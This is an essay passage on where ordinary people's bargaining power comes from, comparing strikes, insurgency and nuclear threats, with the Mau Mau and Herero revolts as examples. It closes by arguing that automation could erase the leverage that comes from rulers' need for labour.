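Ordinary people could call a strike themselves over a wage cut or a cruel foreman, and go back to work the next week. Armed organisations run insurgencies, and they need the people around them to stay silent but often tax and kill those people too. Governments control nuclear weapons. North Korea's arsenal has probably helped protect Kim Jong Un from invasion, but it has not helped feed North Koreans.

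Nuclear threats have also been poor at winning concessions. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2017) examined more than 200 attempts by states to coerce others and found that nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than other states. Matthew Kroenig and others, who focus on crises between nuclear powers, think that a larger arsenal does help, but even on that view it helps most in rare confrontations over very high stakes.

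A threat that would ruin both sides if carried out isn't believable in a small dispute. Suppose unfair treatment costs a country $5 billion a year and war would cost it $500 billion. Nobody would expect it to go to war over that, but the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that it could instead create a small risk of war, for example by putting its forces on alert. A 0.5% risk has an expected cost of $2.5 billion, which might be worth taking once. But if the country did this every month for ten years, the chance of war would reach about 45%, so it couldn't bargain over tariffs, visas and water prices this way.

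Insurgency falls in between, because fighters can raise and lower the level of violence. Britain had largely defeated the Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya by the end of 1956, after killing more than 10,000 rebels. In 1957 it let Africans elect members of the colony's legislature for the first time, and Kenya became independent in 1963. Although the rebels lost, their revolt had made settler rule look too expensive to continue. Britain needed soldiers and taxpayers to sustain that rule, and cheap machines would reduce that need.

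Resistance can also provoke extreme repression. When the Herero of German South West Africa, now Namibia, revolted in 1904, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man found in the colony and to drive out the women and children. Tens of thousands died, many of thirst in the desert. The governor, Theodor Leutwein, had objected to destroying the Herero partly because the colony needed them as herdsmen and labourers. Berlin cancelled the order after about two months, and the Germans forced the survivors to work in camps where many more died. The colony's need for labour gave the Herero little protection, and under broad automation an official arguing for restraint could not appeal to that need at all.
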